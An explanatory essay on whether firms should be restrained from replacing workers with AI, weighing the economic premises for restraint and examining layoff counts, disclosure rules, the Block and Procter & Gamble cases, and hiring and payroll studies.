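# Should Firms Be Restrained from Replacing Workers with AI? Layoffs, Aggregate Harm, Work-Sharing and Basic Income

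## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Firms have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks their employees used to do, such as answering customers, writing software and checking invoices. This substitution can save a firm a good deal of money. The firm keeps the saving, at least until competition pushes its prices down, but part of the cost can fall on the workers who lose their pay, the businesses where they used to spend it, and the governments that pay more in benefits and collect less tax. Some economists conclude that firms left to themselves will replace too many people, and that governments should restrain them with a tax on automation or a legal limit. Others reply that earlier machines raised the same fear and that the economy created new jobs.

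The disagreement is two hundred years old. David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He changed his mind, and in 1821 he added a chapter to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* which said that replacing labour with machines was often "very injurious" to labourers. His example is a capitalist with £13,000 to spend on wages, who sets half his men to building a machine. Afterwards he earns the same £2,000 profit as before, but only £5,500 remains for wages. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think Ricardo was probably influenced by the fate of Britain's handloom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. But he did not want the state to discourage machinery, because he expected that capital would then go abroad and employ nobody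 at home. John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it a temporary phase, and suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work.

### The five premises

The present-day case for restraint has five steps.

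1. Firms are replacing workers with AI.
2. Displaced workers do not soon recover their lost income.
3. Each firm, when it decides how many workers to replace, ignores costs that fall on others.
4. Nothing else in the economy makes up the loss.
5. Restraint does more good than harm, compared with the other remedies.

The efficiency argument for restraint, that the economy as a whole ends up poorer without it, needs all five premises. If premise 1 is false, and firms are blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, then there is no replacement to restrain, though a government might still prepare for some. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that each gain from automation but together lose, and it describes its contribution as "identifying a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis".

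Premise 2 matters just as much. If displaced workers quickly found jobs at their old pay, they would keep spending as before and other firms would lose no sales. If they found better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this is the usual case. They point to Jacobson and colleagues (1993), who found that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

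Premise 3 fails for a monopolist, which would bear the whole loss of sales from its layoffs and so would hold back without any law. Forecasts differ widely on premise 4. In the Citrini scenario, a fictional account of an AI-driven slump that an investment research firm published in 2026, lost wages reduce spending across the economy. Optimists expect cheaper goods and new industries to make up for the loss. Someone could accept all the earlier premises and still reject premise 5, arguing that retraining or cash payments would deal with the harm at a lower cost, or, with Ricardo, that the work would move to another country.

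A case based on fairness needs only premises 1 and 2. Someone may hold that it is wrong for a few thousand people to lose their livelihoods so that shareholders and customers can gain, even if the gains are larger than the losses. That person doesn't have to show that firms ignore costs to others or that total spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas separate the two cases in their algebra, where the extra restraint a planner would want out of concern for workers' incomes does not depend on how many firms compete.

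But the fairness case depends more on premise 5. If the complaint is that workers bear the loss, a government could let firms automate, tax some of the gain and pay it to the workers. A defender of restraint has to explain why preventing replacement is better than compensating workers for it. They might answer that governments seldom pay such compensation in full, or that a job gives people things that money does not. These answers are reasonable, but they are further claims that need their own evidence.

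### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation now treat a job as a collection of tasks and ask which of them a machine takes over. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop this task-based view, and *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) uses it to distinguish forces that raise the demand for labour from forces that lower it.

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, and each claim involves ten tasks that take equal time. AI takes over four of them: reading the form, checking the policy, looking for duplicates and drafting the letter. People still do the other six, so the same number of claims now needs 60 handlers. This reduction in the labour needed is the displacement effect. The insurer may dismiss 40 people, or it may wait for 40 to leave and not replace them. The second case also counts as displacement, because 40 job openings that would have existed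 are gone.

Handling a claim now costs less. If the insurer cuts its premiums and sells a quarter more policies as a result, it needs 75 handlers instead of 60. This is part of the productivity effect. The rest occurs outside the firm, because customers who pay less for insurance have money left for other things, and the businesses that sell those things may hire.

The third force is the creation of new tasks. For example, people may have to audit the AI's decisions and hear appeals from customers whose claims it refused. If this adds two tasks to each claim, people do eight tasks per claim instead of six, and with a quarter more claims to handle, the insurer needs 100 staff again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

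The figures in this example balance only because they were chosen to. If customers hardly respond to cheaper insurance, or if AI costs almost as much as the people it replaces, the productivity effect is small but the displacement is just as large. Higher productivity may not raise wages either, because what a firm is willing to pay depends on how much one more worker would add, not on how much the average worker produces. After the change, each of the insurer's handlers processes more claims, but the insurer may have less use for an additional handler.

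The cotton industry went through both outcomes. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn caused a boom in handloom weaving, which employed many of the former spinners. Then the power loom automated weaving, and no neighbouring trade was growing fast enough to absorb the displaced weavers. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new kinds of work did not become widespread until after about 1850, too late for most of the weavers. More recent American data give some support to the worry. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

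The number of the ten tasks that AI can take is changing quickly. By late 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out many-step jobs on their own, regularly complete programming assignments that would take a skilled developer a full working day or longer. Figures for other kinds of work date from the spring and vary widely by test. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, reported that expert judges preferred the AI's work 83% of the time on 220 workplace tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, while in March the best systems could complete only 2.5% of the longer freelance projects in Scale AI's Remote Labor Index to a human standard.

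### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it, and that the decision-maker neither pays for nor gets paid for. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The owner considers the price of coal but not what the neighbours spend on extra soap, so the factory burns more coal than would be best for everyone taken together.

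With AI, the equivalent of the smoke is mostly lost sales. When a firm cuts jobs, its former workers spend less, and nearly all of what they stop buying came from other firms. Economists call this a demand externality. The firm can also ignore the extra cost of unemployment benefits, unless the government charges it for them.

A decision can harm others without being wasteful, however. A bakery that undercuts its rival takes away the rival's customers, but those customers get cheaper bread, and few people would want a law against it. Replacement is excessive, and not merely painful for some, only if the losses to others are not matched by gains to others. Whether lost sales are matched in this way depends largely on who spends how much.

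The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra unit of income that a person spends. Someone who gets $100 more and spends $90 of it has a marginal propensity to consume of 0.9. People who live from one pay cheque to the next tend to have a higher one than wealthy shareholders do. So when income moves from workers to owners, total spending can fall even if total income stays the same.

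Suppose a firm replaces a worker on $50,000 a year with an AI service that costs $15,000, so its owners gain $35,000. The worker finds a new job at 60% of the old pay, losing $20,000 a year. With a marginal propensity to consume of 0.9, the worker spends $18,000 less. The owners, whose marginal propensity to consume is 0.3, spend $10,500 more. Other businesses therefore lose $7,500 a year in sales, leaving aside what the AI supplier does with its $15,000.

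If the new job instead pays 80% of the old one, the worker loses $10,000 and cuts spending by $9,000. The owners still spend an extra $10,500, so other businesses gain $1,500, even though the AI is the same in both cases. The result would also change if the firm passed its saving on to customers through lower prices, since customers as a group probably spend more of a windfall than shareholders do. Whether replacing workers reduces total spending therefore depends most on the income replacement rate, the share of lost pay that a new job, benefits or other transfers make up.

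### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The most common objection to this reasoning is that it rests on an elementary mistake, the lump-of-labour fallacy. This is the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to be done, so that any work a machine does is permanently lost to people. Walker's *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* traces the phrase to an 1891 article on piece-work by David Schloss, who was criticising workers for holding back their effort so that there would be enough work for everyone.

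The charge now comes up regularly in the debate about AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested billions in AI companies, made it in its May 2026 essay *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. A Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, explained the reasoning more fully in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026). It argues that savings from automation return to the economy as higher wages, higher profits and lower prices, and that people spend these savings, which creates jobs. Farming is one of the strong historical examples. It employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, as the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) recounts, and total employment did not fall.

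Some opponents of automation do make the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. For example, a person who reasons that 30% of jobs will disappear because AI can do 30% of tasks has left out the productivity effect and the new tasks. But the five premises do not require this assumption. A person can accept premise 4, that new work will not make up the loss, while agreeing that the amount of work changes all the time, because it can shrink as well as grow.

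The St. Louis Fed's own explanation shows how the amount of work might shrink. When households spend their wages, the money becomes revenue for businesses, and in the short run this spending determines how many people have jobs. The model is normally used to show that a new worker creates work for others by spending a wage, but it also implies that a worker who loses a wage takes some work away from others. An AI system adds labour without adding a household that spends, and its earnings go to its owners. The St. Louis Fed also grants that adjustment is not always smooth, and that workers with specialised skills may drop out of the labour force. Farm workers and their children had two generations to move into factories and offices, but a fifty-year-old claims handler may not have that long.

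The economist Daniel Susskind accepts that technology increases the amount of work to be done, but he told HRM Online that it is a mistake to assume people will be best placed to do it. He calls this mistake the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". For example, navigation software makes human drivers better today, but it will later make driverless cars better. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind argues that some tasks would remain for people even if machines became more productive at every task, because leaving people idle would be wasteful. He adds that no economic law guarantees enough demand for those tasks to keep everyone in well-paid work.

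Theorists disagree about where wages would settle in such a world. In Restrepo's model in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), they converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) reaches a less bleak conclusion, that labour income can survive near-complete automation if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough or if the capital stock grows fast enough. We can't infer much from either result about the transition, when displaced workers are looking for jobs and firms are looking for customers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the standard production-function models of automation leave out the demand side of the economy, the subject of premise 4.

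## What makes a layoff an AI layoff

The case for restraint assumes that firms are replacing workers with AI. Many employers now cite AI when they announce job cuts, but an announcement is only the employer's own account of its reasons, which may be mistaken or self-serving.

Economists usually define a cause by a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. By this definition, AI caused a layoff only if the firm would not have cut that job at that time had the AI not existed.

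Suppose a software company had 1,000 employees in 2019, doubled to 2,000 by 2022, and then had work for only 1,400. In 2026 it installs an AI coding tool and cuts 800 jobs, and its chief executive attributes all the cuts to the tool. The tool works, but the company would have cut 600 of those jobs anyway. AI therefore caused only 200 of the losses, and the chief executive has overstated its effect fourfold.

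The words "at this time" also matter. If the company would otherwise have kept the 600 surplus workers until 2028, AI cost them two years of pay. In a harder case, a firm might lose its biggest client in the same month that it installs a tool able to do the work it did for that client. Either event alone would have ended the jobs, so the counterfactual test gives the odd result that neither caused the loss. That result is still right for a government deciding whether to restrain replacement, because banning use of the tool would not have saved those jobs.

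### Four ways AI can cost a job

The most obvious case is a layoff where AI already does the work, as it does at the insurer whose claims handlers no longer read forms or draft letters. A firm may also cut staff because it expects AI to do the work later. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted the management professor Peter Cappelli, who urged people to read past the headline of a layoff announcement. He said companies often write only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said.

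Companies can also lay people off to free up money for AI. Amazon laid off 16,000 employees in January 2026, and its chief financial officer attributed this to cost reductions as the company increased its AI spending, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* (2026). Brad Conger, chief investment officer of the investment firm Hirtle Callaghan, thinks many of the current layoffs happen because companies are cutting payroll, their largest expense, to offset what they spend on AI. He told Fortune (2026) in March that his own firm had bought five AI products in six months and found them better at "little functions".

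Finally, a firm can lose customers to AI. A translation agency may lose its contracts because its clients now use a chatbot. The agency then has to lay off its translators, although it may never have bought any AI.

All four kinds of cut can pass the counterfactual test, but they have different policy implications. An automation tax, charged on each task that moves from a worker to a machine, would not apply to a cut that only frees money for data centres, because no task has moved. In the translation example, the tax would have to fall on the agency's clients. When a firm cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work, nobody knows yet whether there will be any substitution to tax, and some firms have had to reverse such cuts.

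Several other causes could explain the same layoffs. Some layoffs correct earlier over-hiring. During the pandemic, online shopping and digital payments grew quickly and borrowing was cheap, so many technology firms hired as if the growth would last, and they had more people than they needed when it slowed. Interest rates also rose steeply from 2022, which made investors less willing to wait for profits and put pressure on firms to cut costs. A firm may also have weak sales, or it may be moving the job to a cheaper country, in which case the worker at home suffers the same loss but is replaced by another person instead of a machine.

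### How the Challenger count works

Most of the figures in news reports come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs. It publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce, sorted by industry, state and the reason employers give. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

According to a guide to economic releases from CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. It leaves out jobs that firms eliminate in small batches over a longer period. It does not separate cuts planned for next month from cuts planned years ahead, or dismissals from jobs that disappear when people leave. The figures are not seasonally adjusted. According to an earlier edition of the guide (CME Group, 2026), some of the "cuts" are unfilled openings, and some never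 take place.

Challenger reports the reasons that employers give and, as Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) points out, does not verify them. The firm appears to assign each cut to one main reason, since it reports its categories as shares of the total. A cut made for several reasons may therefore be counted under only one.

The table gives the main figures. The April and June figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Reports* (2026) for those months, and May's AI figure is the difference between the firm's running totals. The overall totals to November come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures for October and November come from *Human Resources Director*.

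| Period | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers attributed 160% more cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while total announced cuts fell by 41%. The total fell partly because federal cost-cutting had raised the 2025 figure. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of the 2025 cuts to the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. Without those, the fall would be about 21%. Even so, layoffs in 2026 have not been unusually heavy, and in November more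 employers blamed market and economic conditions (33%) than AI.

The AI figure also swings too much to measure how fast the technology is spreading. It was sixteen times higher in November than in October, and one company may explain most of the difference. Procter & Gamble (P&G), the Ohio-based maker of household goods, said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), an article in the Austrian magazine *trend*, puts the number of employees in the affected areas at 52,000, so the plan would remove roughly 10,400 to 15,600 jobs. Challenger recorded 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month and 15,790 in Ohio. If Challenger attributed P&G's plan to AI, as seems likely, this announcement made up between half and three-quarters of the month's AI total. Yet P&G's supply staff work in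 35 countries and the company has until 2030 to make the cuts, so few of the cuts can be American jobs that ended in November.

Changes in how employers label job cuts are a further problem. IT Brew (2025) reported that in the first half of 2025, employers blamed "technological updates" for about 20,000 cuts and AI by name for only 75. The full-year total for AI was 54,836, almost all of it from the second half. AI improved during those months, but hardly enough to explain such a jump. More likely, a few large employers began to name AI, and others began to use the word for changes they would earlier have described in broader terms.

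### Cuts made in anticipation

Much of the evidence that firms cut jobs before AI can do the work comes from a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives by Tom Davenport, a professor of business, and Laks Srinivasan of the Return on AI Institute, a research and advisory body. The respondents were senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, quotes the results in these categories:

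- 39% had made "low to moderate" headcount reductions "in anticipation of AI".
- 21% had made "large" headcount reductions "in anticipation of AI".
- 29% were "hiring fewer people in anticipation of future AI".
- 2% had made "large reductions related to actual AI implementation".

The press release *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (Return on AI Institute, 2026) takes its headline from the ratio of 60% to 2%. This comparison is unfair because the 60% includes anticipatory reductions of every size, while the 2% includes only large reductions that followed actual use of AI. Comparing only large reductions gives 21% to 2%, or about ten to one. The published categories omit small reductions that followed actual use, which may well be the most common kind of real replacement. There is also some doubt about what the 60% did, since Bacudo describes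 them as having "reduced or frozen hiring", which is much milder than dismissing people.

The institute also has a commercial interest. It is the research partner of Scaled Agile, which sells management training, and the press release emphasises that firms which train their leaders and teams do better with AI. But even if the true ratio is well below ten to one, a large share of executives were acting on a forecast.

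Such forecasts have tended to overstate job losses. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisation within a year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reported that only 14% of respondents a year later said it had, but that the share expecting a reduction in the following year had risen to 39%.

Finance chiefs expected AI to remove many more jobs in 2026 than employers have announced. For a working paper described by Fortune (2026), economists surveyed 750 chief financial officers at US firms, and 44% planned some AI-related cuts. The economists scaled this up to about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4% of the total, which is three and a half times the number of cuts that employers had attributed to AI by the end of November. Part of the gap may be vacancies that firms quietly left unfilled, and part is probably overestimation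 of the kind McKinsey found. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a May version of the research, described AI use at most firms as "widespread but shallow" and consisting mainly of subscriptions. Firms that use AI mainly through chatbot subscriptions have probably not yet automated many whole jobs.

These surveys are already getting old, though. AI agents now complete programming assignments that were too long for them in December 2025, so some of the firms that cut early may now have the tools they were counting on. If so, cuts made on a guess have become real displacement, and neither Challenger's count nor the survey would record the change.

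### Why firms overstate AI's role, and why they hide it

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. A chief executive who cuts jobs in the mistaken belief that AI will do the work is not AI washing, though the cuts affect the statistics in much the same way.

The most obvious motive for blaming layoffs on AI is the share price. A company that says AI lets it do more with fewer people is promising higher profits, rather than admitting that it hired too many people or is selling less than it hoped. Investors have at times rewarded anything connected with AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reports that shares in Allbirds, a maker of trainers, rose by about 600% after it announced a move away from footwear and into AI. Cappelli told Fortune that companies had previously announced layoffs because the news lifted their shares, until investors noticed that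 some of the layoffs never happened.

Work Forward lists other motives for attributing layoffs to AI. Blaming AI is politically safer than blaming the president's tariffs. Managers may also want to frighten the remaining employees into using the new tools. And a technology company that sells AI, or has spent billions on it, needs to show that AI saves money somewhere, and can point to cuts in its own workforce.

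But firms also have reasons to keep quiet about replacing workers with AI. A company that admits to it may anger customers and attract attention from unions and legislators. It may also need its employees' help to make the software work, and they have little reason to help if they think they are training their replacement. Much replacement is also easy to hide, because a firm can leave vacancies unfilled without announcing anything.

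These motives bias the Challenger figures in opposite directions, so marking the figures down would not correct them. The AI total probably includes many cuts that AI did not cause and omits many that it did.

### What disclosure rules have yielded

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers officially whether technology contributed to a mass layoff. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) rules require larger employers to give 90 days' notice of such layoffs, and the notice form now has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks the box must specify whether the technology was AI or something else, as TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are* explains.

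National Law Review (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and that none of them named AI or automation. Automation covers far more than AI, so it is hard to believe that it contributed to none of these layoffs. Firms that blame AI in front of investors may be less willing to do so on a government form, where the statement could bring questions and has no benefit. Or their lawyers may think it is safer to leave the box on the form empty when a layoff has several causes.

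The form also misses many job cuts by design. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), lawyers who summarised the rules, give two thresholds for a mass layoff: 25 or more full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the staff at the site, or 250 or more regardless of the share. A firm that dismissed 200 of the 1,000 people at an office would meet neither threshold, and a firm that replaced its staff gradually as they left wouldn't either.

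A bill in the US Congress would collect more information. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would have to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining resulting from AI, MeriTalk reported. The department would compile the reports for the public. The Senate referred the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker, updated on 3 August 2026, did not list it among enacted laws.

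Counting unfilled positions would improve on both New York's form and Challenger's tally. But the bill would still let employers decide which cuts are "due to" AI, and the firms that leave New York's box empty could also report zero to Washington. A report would be more useful if it also included facts an outsider can check, such as which tool the firm uses, when it started using it and which tasks the tool does.

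### Tests that do not rely on the employer's word

With facts like these, outsiders can judge for themselves whether a particular layoff was an AI layoff. No single test is conclusive, but together the tests can rule out some explanations.

Over-hiring is a good explanation for a layoff if the cut only brings headcount back to where it would be had the firm kept growing at its pre-2020 rate. The firm also probably had too many people if revenue per employee had fallen well below its 2019 level before the layoff. A rise in revenue per employee afterward is weak evidence that AI was the cause, because dismissing idle staff raises it too.

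The date the firm began using the tool is often more revealing. AI cannot already have been doing the work if the firm had only started a trial when it announced the cut. Even a finished tool takes time to adopt, because someone has to connect it to the company's systems and check its output.

The jobs that disappear should also match what the tool can do. A company that installs an AI system for customer service can plausibly attribute customer service layoffs to it, but needs another explanation for dismissing recruiters and office managers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, does not see AI replacing workers en masse in the data. The article adds that an AI plan that does not specify the work it redesigns looks a lot like plain cost cutting.

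The remaining tests take longer. If the firm produces as much as before, at the same quality, then someone or something else is doing the dismissed workers' tasks, but it could be their overworked colleagues rather than AI. If output falls, the firm may have become smaller. If the same jobs reappear at a contractor or in a foreign office, or the firm advertises them again a year later, AI did not replace the people who held them.

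### Block

On 26 February 2026, Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Banking Dive, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that a much smaller team using the company's new AI tools could "do more and do it better". Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported.

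Weak sales do not explain the cut. Gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, 24% higher than a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Over-hiring is harder to rule out. Dorsey acknowledged that Block hired too many people during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said the company had corrected this by mid-2024. Yet before the cut it still had more than 10,000 employees, compared with about 3,800 at the end of 2019. Growth of about 8% a year from 2019 would have brought it to the new total of just under 6,000. But Block was already expanding fast before the pandemic, so it is unclear from its earlier growth how many people it should have now.

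Block was already shrinking, which is a bigger problem for Dorsey's account. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that Block was telling hundreds of employees they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. If those jobs are part of the 4,000, as many as 1,000 of the cuts were coming anyway.

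Block has a better case than many companies that the tool came before the layoffs. It had already built its own AI tool, Goose, and Dorsey said that the company was already seeing the effects internally. He also wrote that the tools were improving "faster every week", which suggests that he was counting partly on future versions. The evidence that the tools could do the jobs that were cut is weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the people who lost their jobs worked on AI themselves, including a woman who had joined only weeks earlier to build it. Block presumably dismissed her for some reason other than an AI system having learned to do her job in those weeks.

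Block set a target of $12.2 billion in gross profit for 2026. Meeting it would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because gross profit in the last quarter of 2025, multiplied by four, was already about $11.5 billion. A payments company earns money each time a customer uses its service, and customers will keep using it for a while even if the company has dismissed the people who design new products. Better evidence would be Block launching products and resolving complaints as quickly as before, without rehiring.

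The evidence suggests that AI caused some of Block's cuts, since a growing, profitable company with working AI tools had little other reason to go from cutting 10% to cutting 40%. But part of that increase was based on what Dorsey expected AI to do, and the market's response gave him a good reason to attribute all of it to AI.

### Procter & Gamble

By contrast, most of the jobs P&G plans to cut are in factories and warehouses, and the cuts will take until 2030. Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026) describes the plan as part of a programme to save up to $10 billion over four financial years while the company expands automation in manufacturing and logistics.

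P&G wants to automate the same operations in which it will cut staff, so the technology matches the jobs well. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) mentions a supply-chain programme, Supply 3.0, on which the company has worked for several years. The long history of this automation makes AI's part in the cuts harder to isolate. Factories have been installing robots and conveyor systems for decades, and some of what P&G now plans would probably have happened without any recent advance in AI. Workers may lose just as much whichever machine replaces them, but cuts caused by older machinery are not evidence about AI.

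P&G also has ordinary reasons to save money. TMTPost's *宝洁计划到2030年削减最多30%制造和物流员工* cites growing pressure on prices, and commodity costs that the company expects to add $1.4 billion to its spending this financial year. Weak demand is a less likely cause, since sales grew by 4% in the quarter to September, excluding acquisitions and currency changes. Cost pressure and automation are compatible explanations in this case. Higher costs can lead a company to buy a machine that it could have bought earlier, and then the jobs would have survived if either the pressure or the machine had been absent.

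Over four years, P&G may be able to make many of the cuts without dismissing anyone. A workforce that shrinks by a quarter in that time loses about 7% a year, and ordinary departures could cover much of this if the company did not replace the people who left. The people affected would then be future applicants, who would not know that the jobs might have existed.

The target includes contractors, so P&G cannot meet it by dismissing its own warehouse staff and rehiring them through an agency. P&G could still meet it by buying more finished goods or delivery services from other companies, whose employees are not part of the 52,000.

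## What hiring, payroll and unemployment data show

Layoff counts will not include the applicants P&G won't hire before 2030, because they never held the jobs. To find such people, economists look at how many workers firms hire, how many people work in each occupation, and how long the unemployed search for work. Recent American studies mostly agree that layoffs have stayed low and that hiring is weak, but they disagree about how much of that weakness AI has caused.

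### Layoffs and jobs never offered

A dismissed worker loses a wage. If a firm instead leaves a vacancy unfilled, the loss falls on whoever would have got the job, perhaps a recent graduate or someone who lost a job elsewhere for an unrelated reason. Other businesses lose this person's spending just as they would after a dismissal.

Unemployment can rise this way without any increase in layoffs. Suppose a town has 10,000 people who have or want a job. Each month, 1% of the employed lose their jobs and 24% of the unemployed find one. If 400 people are unemployed, 96 people lose a job each month and 96 find one, so unemployment stays at 4%.

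Then firms become slower to hire, and only 19% of the unemployed find work each month. In the first month, 96 people lose their jobs, as before, but only 76 find one. Unemployment rises until 500 people are unemployed. At that point, 95 people lose a job each month and 95 find one. The unemployment rate has risen from 4% to 5%, although layoffs have fallen slightly, and the average job search has lengthened from about four months to more than five. In general, unemployment settles at s / (s + f), where s is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month and f is the share of the unemployed who find one.

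In the autumn of 2026, American employers were laying off few workers but also hiring slowly. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, 1% of payrolls, and that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking* (2026) reports that in most age and education groups, long-term unemployment (six months or more) accounts for a larger share of unemployment than before the pandemic.

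### Job finding in exposed occupations

To see whether AI contributed to this, researchers sort occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and check whether the more exposed ones have fared worse. This comparison controls for anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general fall in spending, but not for other shocks that hit the exposed occupations harder.

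*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland) found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs any faster than before.

Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) examined how much of the national slowdown in job finding this could explain. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, they separated people who are almost always employed from those who are unemployed more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the steadily employed group and 2 points for the other. The declines in the Great Recession were 19 and 10 points, so the recent slowdown has been more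 concentrated among people with stable careers. Since 2023, it has been worst in occupations highly exposed to AI, including programming, financial analysis and engineering.

But few of the unemployed are steady workers from exposed occupations. In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculated that this group accounts for at most about a third of the national decline since mid-2023, while workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half. They attribute the unusual part of the slowdown to AI and the larger part to general weakness in hiring. The attribution to AI is less secure, because the end of the pandemic hiring boom would also have made it harder for programmers to find work.

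*What is really happening to jobs*, a research brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), found no extra unemployment in exposed occupations. After 2022, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The brief uses the same household survey as the Richmond articles but a different measure of exposure. The Richmond measure compares an occupation's tasks with the capabilities described in AI patents. The comparison group may also matter, because the least exposed occupations include construction, which suffers when interest rates are high. This could hide an effect of AI on the most exposed occupations.

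Unemployment figures are also a poor guide to how new graduates fare, because surveys classify unemployed people by their last occupation and some graduates have never had one. Others go straight from college into work and are never unemployed. The Dallas Fed found that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them were going straight into work. Layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed accounted for less of the decline.

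### Young workers on company payrolls

Payroll records avoid this problem because they count the people who hold jobs. The best-known study of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses anonymised data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how far large language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

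Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The researchers say that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the others, since 89 workers for every 100 at the start is 19% less than 110. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

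About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not the share of jobs that disappeared. Some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the less exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%.

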